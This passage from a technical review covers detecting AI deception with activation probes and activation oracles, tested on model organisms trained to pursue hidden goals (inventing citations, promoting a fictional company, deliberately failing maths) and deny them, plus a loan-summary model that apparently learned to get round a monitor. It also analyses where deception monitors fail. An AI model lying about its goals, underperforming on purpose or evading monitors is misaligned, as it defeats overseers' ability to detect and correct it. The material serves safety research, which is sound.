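2. **Neutral elicitation.** The model says it reliably when asked without pressure, and contradicts it only under some pressure or incentive.
3. **Training-instilled belief.** The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without absorbing it.

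A false statement is a contextual falsehood if the first criterion applies, and a careful reader could detect it from the transcript alone. For example, the model might say that all the tests passed when the tool's report shows that some failed. If the first criterion doesn't apply, the statement is an introspective falsehood. For example, a model's denial that it has a hidden goal reads the same whether or not it has one, so nobody can label the denial true or false without knowing more about the model.

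These criteria are much weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, which also require consistency across rewordings and subjects and evidence that the model uses the belief. But the weaker criteria let researchers label many examples. FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, all involving contextual falsehoods or well-known facts, so the same labels apply to any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

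Training on such labels raises the reporter problem, because a probe could succeed by predicting what a careful reader would conclude from the transcript. The introspective tests are the important ones because a probe that does only this should fail them.

About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four cases.

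| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| honest | yes | no |
| deceptive | no | no |
| honest | no | yes |
| deceptive | yes | yes |

The reply is false when it doesn't match the honesty of the first answer, so the training label depends on whether two facts agree, which a linear probe could not work out from those facts alone. Yet linear probes trained on FIBS did well on most of the larger models, so the mismatch must be at least partly linearly readable by the time the model replies. The model may have compared the two facts itself, though Marks's experiments with "Alice" and "not" showed that such combinations can also become linearly readable for no obvious purpose.

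### Nonlinearity or a wider view?

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on FIBS, all using activations from the same six layers:

- The linear ensemble is a set of six linear probes, one per layer, each reading a single token near the end of the transcript. It averages their results.
- The MLP ensemble reads the same activations but replaces each linear probe with an MLP with 256 hidden units.
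- The covariance probe reads every token in the final user and assistant turns. It joins the six layers together, compresses the result, and uses both its average over the tokens and how its coordinates vary together.
- The axial probe reads the same tokens and layers with a small transformer, which attends across tokens and then across layers.

They compared the probes on agents that were secretly doing a side task their users had not asked for. On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, the largest model they tested.

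| Probe | Nonlinear? | Tokens read | Trainable parameters for Kimi K3 | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | no | one | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | yes | one | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | yes | final two turns | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | yes | final two turns | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The first two probes read the same activations, so comparing them isolates the effect of nonlinearity. The score rises from 0.89 to 0.94, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs falls from 11% to 6%. This is the best evidence in this study that a nonlinear probe can catch something a linear one misses. The other two probes reduce the share further, to 2%, with fewer parameters than the MLP ensemble, so greater capacity can't explain their lead. The wider span of tokens and layers they read is a more likely reason.

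It isn't clear why Kimi K3 is different. Unlike the other models, it keeps its earlier written reasoning in the transcript by default. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for Nemotron-3 models, the two wide-span probes did not gain a similar lead.

Scores also improved with more training data, and on each of the three largest models they were still rising at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. On one model, drawing the transcripts from more families made little difference once there were at least 15,000 of them, changing the average AUROC by at most 0.015.

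Two introspective tests also help separate the effects of nonlinearity and span. In one, models answered exam questions consistently, then changed their answers after seeing a hint. The probes had to detect whether a model falsely claimed that it would have given the same answer without the hint. The two wide-span probes consistently beat both ensembles, so an MLP that read a single token was not enough to match them. In the other test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so nonlinearity had little room to improve detection. This test was easier than it sounds because it excluded the 81% to 92% of answers that an AI judge did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

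### Can probes detect a hidden goal?

The strongest test of introspective falsehoods used model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, all based on Qwen3.6-27B. Each pursued a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on AI safety or steering customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied it when asked. The probes had to separate these false denials from the same organism's honest denials of goals it did not have. The researchers removed the organism's written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

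They also used a baseline that needs no probe, called the self-report score. It compares how likely the model is to answer "No" to that question with how likely it is to answer "Yes". The table gives AUROCs.

| Hidden behaviour | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
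| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

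The axial probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. The linear ensemble did almost as well overall, and the MLP ensemble did slightly worse than the linear one. On the organism that assumes the user is a woman, the linear ensemble beat both the MLP ensemble and the axial probe by about nine points. These results give no evidence that a false denial leaves a trace that only a nonlinear probe can decode.

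The self-report score did about as well as the probes, and much better on the two gender organisms. An organism may report that it answered truthfully, yet give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest denial. Similarly, Villuri and colleagues found that most of the information the probe decoded in their logic problems was already in the model's output scores.

The Bird Labs organism has the goal only when its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer. For users on the free tier, it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. The axial probe's AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free users. The drop shows that the probe responded to more than the words of the denial. But if it responded only to lying, its AUROC for free users should have been about 0.5, because all of those denials were honest. Some of its score must come from something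 else, perhaps a trace of the Bird Labs training that remains when the goal is inactive.

All four probes did badly on the organism that fails maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has this goal when asked about it, even though it behaves as if it does. The organism was also the hardest for an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. When the researchers put an example of the behaviour earlier in the transcript, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

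That improvement fits their explanation, but another explanation also fits. With a wrong maths answer already in the transcript, the denial is closer to a contextual falsehood, which is what the probe was trained on. The researchers also kept only lies where the organism's reasoning revealed the goal, so before each denial it had written that it was trained to underperform. They ran the probe on the transcript without that reasoning. The belief may have been absent from those activations, or the probe may have failed to detect it.

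### Why did an earlier study find that probes failed?

Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, who reported in June 2026 that probes worked poorly on them. They built these organisms because they doubted that earlier ones were lying. A model trained to deny something may repeat the denial without believing it is false. On 17.5% to 20% of questions, Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for such organisms, confessed to four hidden behaviours it had never learned.

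Cooney and colleagues' own organisms reason openly about the hidden behaviour before denying it. The team also checked some of the beliefs indirectly. For instance, they asked the gender organisms to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending shows the speaker's gender. On new tasks like this, the organisms based on Qwen3.6 acted on the gender they had learned 78% of the time.

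Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes. The first followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie?" and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They tried an MLP as well as linear probes when searching for the best version of each, so the option of a nonlinear probe did not prevent the failure.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
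|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The probes failed partly because Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds on ordinary chat, and those thresholds did not suit the organisms. The probes still ranked answers much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.75.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their axial probe on the same seven types of organism and got a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried linear probes that read a single layer and token, which had medians from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. Even compared with the best of these layers, the axial probe's design accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two studies. The rest could come from differences in the test questions, the versions of Qwen or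 the training data. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe only on the organism's own answers about which country a city is in. On the organism that fails maths questions, the axial probe did no better than the "did you lie?" probe.

The figure of 0.94 also comes from transcripts that include the organism's written reasoning, where it states its hidden goal, so its denial is a contextual falsehood by the FIBS criteria. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the axial probe's median on the seven organisms was 0.90, still well above 0.75, though the conditions differ.

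Neither study shows how much of the axial probe's advantage comes from nonlinearity, because neither tested a linear probe that reads as many tokens and layers. Such a probe could average each layer's activations over the final two turns, concatenate the six averages, and take a weighted sum of the result. If it reached 0.98 on Kimi K3, the axial probe's lead there would be due to reading more tokens and layers. If it stayed near 0.89, the extra tokens and layers would help only a probe that can combine them nonlinearly.

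## What if the decoder is itself a language model?

Some researchers use an entire language model as the decoder, which is far larger than the axial probe. It answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences, so a user can ask about things nobody trained a probe for, such as whether the model has a goal it would deny. But the decoder also has most of the target model's knowledge and can reason, so it could supply much more of the answer itself than an MLP could.

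### How a language model reads activations

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. It copies an activation from one run of the target model into a second run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model completes the sentence.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a training step. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers give the target model a prompt that embeds some attribute, such as a persona or a goal, and record the model's activations. They then fine-tune a decoder to take those activations and a question about the attribute, and produce the right answer. A commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

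Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains a layer number, a question, and one placeholder token for each activation it will receive. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at placeholder i:

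hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as the oracle's own vector. This lets the oracle take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- **System prompts.** The oracle answers questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should take.
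- **Classification.** It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?"
- **Context prediction.** It predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations it receives.

Later oracles receive more of the target's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding in activations from several layers and token positions at once, and training on text that the target wrote. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a method from Choi and colleagues that passes activations from every layer of the target into the corresponding layer of a 27-billion-parameter oracle. In some training examples, the oracle has to predict the target's response or next reasoning step.

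Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* in August 2026. Transluce's longer-term aim is a model that can oversee other models. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) lists questions such a model should answer, including whether another model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. A larger oracle may decode more from the activations, but it also knows more and reasons better, so it will also guess better.

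### Secrets that the prompt does not reveal

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles do more than guess by using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. The oracles had trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning, so their training data did not include the secrets.

One set is 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that play the game Taboo. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The models did not reveal the word when the researchers prompted them to, so the researchers passed the activations from that prompt to the oracle with a direct question. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

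A short calculation shows why 21% is good evidence. Suppose the 20 models have different words and receive the same prompts, and the oracle's answer depends only on the prompt. Let p(w) be the probability that it answers w. Its average accuracy is then

[p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(w₂₀)] / 20 ≤ 1/20

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An oracle that ignored the secrets could therefore score at most 5%, even if it knew the list of words. The other 16 points must come from differences between the models' activations.

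The oracle may still have inferred the word instead of reading it. A human player guesses "gold" from hints such as "metal" and "ring". If the activations encode the hints the model is about to give, the oracle could infer the word in the same way. It would then have computed the answer itself, as an MLP probe does when it compares a with b.

In the second test, the models tailor their answers to a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender. There are two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. Oracles trained only on system prompts scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, so their success depended heavily on the learning rate.

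The third test is weaker evidence. In it, a version of Llama 3.3 70B follows instructions hidden in its prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. But anyone who can decode base64 can read this secret in the prompt, although Karvonen and colleagues write that the prompt alone does not reveal any of the secrets. The oracle might therefore have recovered the encoded string from the activations and decoded it without using anything the target had worked out.

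On one of the three tests, a method that needs no access to activations did better than the oracle. The method starts a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what the prompt contributes, so it is harder for the oracle to answer from the text. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the bad advice. An earlier method scored the same.

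### What the decoder can supply by itself

In most other tests, the prompt contains enough information to work out the answer. As discussed earlier, a language model's activations almost always identify its prompt. An oracle that recovers the prompt can answer any question a capable reader could answer from the text. Because the oracle is a copy of the target, it can also work out much of what the target could have worked out, whether or not the target ever did.

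An oracle's training may even encourage this, because predicting the preceding tokens is practice in recovering text. Training on the question "Is this statement true?" also rewards the oracle for knowing the facts rather than for reporting what the target believes. So when the target sincerely states something false, an oracle that recovers the sentence and knows it is false may report a lie. This is the reporter problem again, but here the reporter can reason about almost anything the target can.

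*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this worry on LatentQA's training method and on Patchscopes. The paper calls information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. The first tests used six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and decoder, the LatentQA decoder averaged 64%, and so did the same model when given the text and the question but no activations. With Ministral 8B, the decoder averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%.

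They then trained a model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama answered 64% of questions correctly, averaged over the six categories, and the LatentQA decoder answered 61% from the same layer. The decoder did better on two categories and worse on three. High scores on these questions therefore show that the activations preserve the text, but they provide little evidence about what the target model does with it.

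For a harder test, Li and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people and fine-tuned a target model on them, so that it learned each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes associated with the person's name. In a second, the researchers shuffled them among people. In a third, they invented both the names and the attributes. The table gives averages over the six attributes for Llama.

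| Facts about people | Has the target learned them? | Has the decoder learned them? | Text-only model (%) | LatentQA decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | yes | no | 15 | 33 |
| Shuffled | yes | no | 1 | 3.5 |
| Invented | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| Invented, at most ten answers per attribute | yes | yes | not tested | 24 |
| Invented, decoder trained as in the row above | no | yes | not tested | 27 |

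The decoder scored 33% on stereotyped facts but only 3.5% on shuffled ones, so the 33% is weak evidence that it had privileged information. When the decoder read activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

The zeros are less of a problem than they look, because the decoder would have had to produce invented words it had never seen. The last two rows are a more serious problem, because the decoder did no worse when the target had never learned the facts, so its success didn't depend on the target knowing them. It could have recovered the person's name from the activations and recalled the rest from its own training.

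### Facts that only the target knows

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with 100 fictional people. The target read "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had to give attributes such as the person's favourite food. On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, but oracles trained on fewer kinds of task did about as well as the full one.

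This test reverses Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the target, rather than the decoder, has learned arbitrary facts. The decoder can't supply those facts from its own knowledge or reasoning. An oracle could infer a Taboo word from related ideas, but it can't infer a person's favourite food from a shuffled name. So although the rise from 5% to 14% is smaller than the Taboo result, it is better evidence that the oracle reads what the target has learned.

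A wrong answer on this test doesn't show that the oracle missed something in the activations. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. A model may store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when a question requires it. The activations for the name alone then wouldn't contain the fact. On a related dataset, even linear probes reached only 25%.

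Comparing the same oracle on two targets is a more general control:

gain = P(correct | target with the secret) − P(correct | original model)

For the decoder that had learned the invented facts, the gain is 24 − 27, or −3 percentage points. For Taboo, it averages at least 16 points, as calculated earlier.

A text-only baseline should also have as much knowledge as the decoder and the same training in answering questions. Li and colleagues note that their text-only model was at a disadvantage because it tended to write long answers and they scored only the first 20 tokens.

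These controls matter most for questions about belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It averages over both orders of the two options because the oracle may favour whichever comes last. This removes the order bias, but if the prompt looks like a test, the oracle could still recognise that by itself. Comparing the target model with its original version on the same prompts would help separate the target's belief from the oracle's.

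### How oracles do on less artificial tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found both problems outside tests with planted secrets. In one experiment, a model changed its answer to match the user's preference, then wrote a justification that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this kind of reasoning from reasoning that wasn't influenced by the user's preference. It was better at explaining why a model had backtracked in its reasoning, but a follow-up experiment suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers drew mostly on its own knowledge. The oracles showed some ability on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting researchers' subtle changes to the target's activations before the effects appeared in the target's text.

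Oracles also tend to answer when they shouldn't. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and found that it often guessed. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles are overconfident when they state their confidence in words. It also describes a partial remedy, sampling several answers and keeping one only if enough of them agree. This can filter out random guesses, but an oracle that relies on its own knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time.

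### Descriptions that researchers can check

Two methods from 2026 train the decoder without question-answer pairs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that trains two copies of a target model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported such findings with other methods. Auditing agents with these descriptions also did better than the baselines on a benchmark that involves finding out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned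 model.

However, an accurate reconstruction could come from a description that only recovers the prompt. The second model starts as a copy of the target, so it could recompute the activation from a description that repeated the prompt word for word. The reward penalises descriptions that leave out information, but it doesn't distinguish the target's conclusions from the text it was given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

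Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a decoder to take an activation from a target model and write example texts that produce an activation in nearly the same direction. Anyone can check an example by running the target model on it. A text that reflects only the decoder's own knowledge would fail this check unless it produced the right activation. The method recovered the hidden outputs of backdoors (behaviours that a trigger sets off) more often than a search through existing text. Even when an example passes the check, researchers still have to interpret what it has in common with the original text.

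### When there is no clean model to start from

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the oracle was a copy of the original model, and only the target had learned the secret. A developer auditing a new model may not have such a clean copy. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this problem and report that oracles "significantly underperform without a safe base model", according to MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026).

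Training an oracle on a secretive model's activations can cause a similar problem even if the oracle starts from a clean model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on the same questions and answers but with activations from different versions of Qwen3-8B, including Taboo models, and describes the oracles' blind spots for specific concepts. If a secret word was present throughout the training activations but never helped with an answer, the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

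Fornasiere and colleagues tested a worst case, in which the oracle started from a model that fully expressed the unwanted trait. They leave open whether an oracle built from an early checkpoint, before the model acquired the trait, could audit a later checkpoint.

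## What may a deception monitor's alarm, or its silence, be taken to show?

An activation oracle answers in sentences, but a deployed monitor usually produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. What the alarm shows depends on whether the monitor only has to predict a label or people also read the alarm as a claim about what the model believes.

### Filters that only have to predict a label

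Companies already use probes to catch requests for dangerous help. Such a filter is good if its labels are right, regardless of whether the model or the probe computed them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations. During development, the researchers trained the probe on labels from a separate language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The probe therefore learned to reproduce that model's judgements, whether or not Claude itself recognised the danger. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger text classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking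 it and found one serious weakness.

When choosing thresholds for their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The table shows the weighted error over all their tests and two of the rates used to calculate it.

| Filter | Weighted error (%) | Attacks missed in very long prompts (%) | Harmless very long prompts flagged (%) |
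|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Nonlinear probe, highest score over short windows | 2.64 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 2.04 | 6.06 | 0.7 |

The nonlinear probe did much better overall than either linear probe. It also combines tokens differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from nonlinearity. For a filter, the source of the gain matters only to engineers who want to improve it. The same is true of the gains that Oldfield and colleagues got from polynomial terms on harmful prompts. A filter's weaknesses are also failures of prediction. For example, the nonlinear probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

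### When the alarm is about a belief

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can help even if it responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could then base a safety argument on that claim.

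A probe can satisfy the weak hope without satisfying the strong one. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes on cases where the model used false or deceptive text honestly, such as answering sarcastically, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating a deceptive line supplied by the user. The probes often raised false alarms, which suggests that they respond more to the wording and framing of a text than to any intention to deceive.

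An expressive probe can also score well by evaluating the transcript itself. In the earlier example, where the model falsely claimed that all the tests had passed, a probe that covers enough tokens could recover the tool's report and the model's claim from the activations and compare them. It would raise an alarm whether the model was lying or had misread the report and believed what it wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues' first criterion for belief would count both cases as lies, because the transcript contains clear evidence of the failures. The alarm is useful to an engineer either way, but it doesn't show which happened.

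A sharper test uses identical transcripts from models with different beliefs. Suppose model A has a hidden goal, model B does not, and both deny it in the same words. Let s(T) be any score that depends only on the transcript T. Because the two sets of transcripts are the same, the score passes any threshold equally often in both:

share of A's lies flagged = share of B's honest denials flagged

Any detector that judges only the transcript therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. A higher score must come from differences between the two models' activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe passed a test of this kind, with 94% recall and 3% false alarms.

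However, training a model to have a goal also makes it familiar with the subject, so the difference a probe detects between the activations might come from familiarity rather than belief. To help rule this out, researchers could train a third model on just as much text about the goal without giving it the goal, so that its denials would be honest. If the probe flagged those denials too, it would be detecting something other than lying.

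### Where trustworthy labels come from

All these tests require knowing which statements are lies. Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of examples labelled this way is the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception. They want examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and they describe several ways an apparent example can turn out to be something else.

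The behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have planned to get around the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, including the model's evidence about the monitor, and see whether the wording changes.

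The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, along with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, but an actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

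A third possibility is that the prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty convincing Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After the first prompt, Gemini may be sincere when it denies being Gemini.

Mislabelled examples are a particular problem for flexible probes because these probes can learn patterns other than deception from them. If most of the "deceptive" transcripts are role-play, a probe that detects role-play will do well in training and on any test set that researchers build the same way.

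Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and find none sufficient. Collecting known falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did, avoids questions about intention, but someone must still establish what the model believed. Written reasoning that states a plan to deceive gives clear labels, but if every deceptive example contains such reasoning, the test can't show whether a detector works on a model that doesn't write out its plans. Researchers can try to fine-tune a false belief into a model, but must then check that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

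Cooney and colleagues point to a circularity in any such test. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect in some setting. The organisms in their own study revealed their beliefs in written reasoning, which favored the detector that read it. A good score on such tests doesn't show how well a probe would detect lies that no other method can, which are the lies for which a probe is most needed.

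### How many alarms are real?

Even if a monitor detects lies, most of its alarms will be false when lies are rare enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe caught 94% of false denials on the Bird Labs organism, at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones. Suppose a monitor with these rates checks 100,000 answers, of which 1 in 1,000 is a lie. It would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 1,998 honest answers, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

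| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 2,092 | 97,908 | 100,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,092 alarms, or about 4.5%, flag actual lies, so an alarm is not proof of a lie. But only 0.1% of all answers are lies, so investigators would find lies far more often by checking flagged answers than by checking answers at random.

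A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. An alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by the ratio of the two rates, 0.94 / 0.02 = 47. The odds start at 1 to 999, so

after one alarm: 47 to 999, or 4.5%

after two alarms: 47 × 47 = 2,209 to 999, or 69%

In the example, both checks would flag about 88 lies and 40 honest answers. Requiring both to flag an answer would miss 12 lies instead of 6. How often an alarm is correct also depends on how common lies are. If 1 answer in 100 is a lie, an alarm from one check is correct 32% of the time, and an alarm from both is correct 96% of the time. If 1 in 10,000 is a lie, the figures are 0.5% and 18%.

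Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose role-play tends to set off both checks, so that the second flags half of the first one's false alarms instead of 2%. About 999 false alarms then remain, and only 8% of double alarms are real. Retraining the same MLP from a new random start would probably not help much, because both copies would learn from the same labels. A check that uses a different kind of evidence is better, such as one based on the agent's logs or a classifier that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, though, so it is better evidence that the two methods miss different attacks than that they raise different false alarms.

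The 2% false-alarm rate may not hold in deployment either. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the alarm threshold using honest answers from the same organism, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. False alarms also add up when a monitor checks an agent after every action. If each honest action has an independent 2% chance of setting off the alarm, an honest agent that takes 100 actions has an 87% chance of setting it off at least once.

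Label errors make it hard even to measure how many alarms are real. The 0.74% error rate in the FIBS labels matters little when half the examples are lies. But if the same rate applied to the 100,000 answers above, only 100 of which are lies, about 740 labels would be wrong, nearly all on honest answers.

### What silence shows

A monitor's silence is also easy to misread. A linear probe can miss information that a small MLP decodes, as the agreement problem showed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a different failure, in which a linear probe could have decoded the information but was trained on the wrong data.

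In the experiment's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who is asking | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |

Jayabahu trained linear probes to decode the secret bit. With an ally, the bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies may learn either one. If it learns the required answer, it will get every rival case backwards. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. On the rival cases, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations.

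A score as far below 0.5 as the 0.006, like the earlier 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge, means that the probe found relevant information but ranked the cases backwards. It does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Training a nonlinear probe only on allies would have left the same ambiguity, because the labels would have matched both the truth and the required answer. The probes needed examples in which the two differed.

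The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed training set was also about twice as large. That set also included labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have decoded just a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on mixed data stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models deceived reliably in that version. Jayabahu also tested whether the trained Gemma model used what the probe decoded, by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations. This made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

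Training can also change what a probe reads, even when the training doesn't target the probe. Jayabahu cites a study in which reinforcement learning left probes with an average AUROC of 0.376 outside their original domain.

How reassuring silence is depends on the monitor's recall for the kind of lie in question. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would deny it. The developer asks, the model denies it, and the monitor stays silent. If the monitor catches 94% of such lies and flags 2% of honest denials, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

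(0.30 × 0.06) / (0.30 × 0.06 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 2.6%

That would meet the 95% standard in Cooney and colleagues' example. If the monitor catches half of such lies, the chance falls only to 18%. Asking the question again would add little if the monitor missed the first lie because its training data contained nothing similar.

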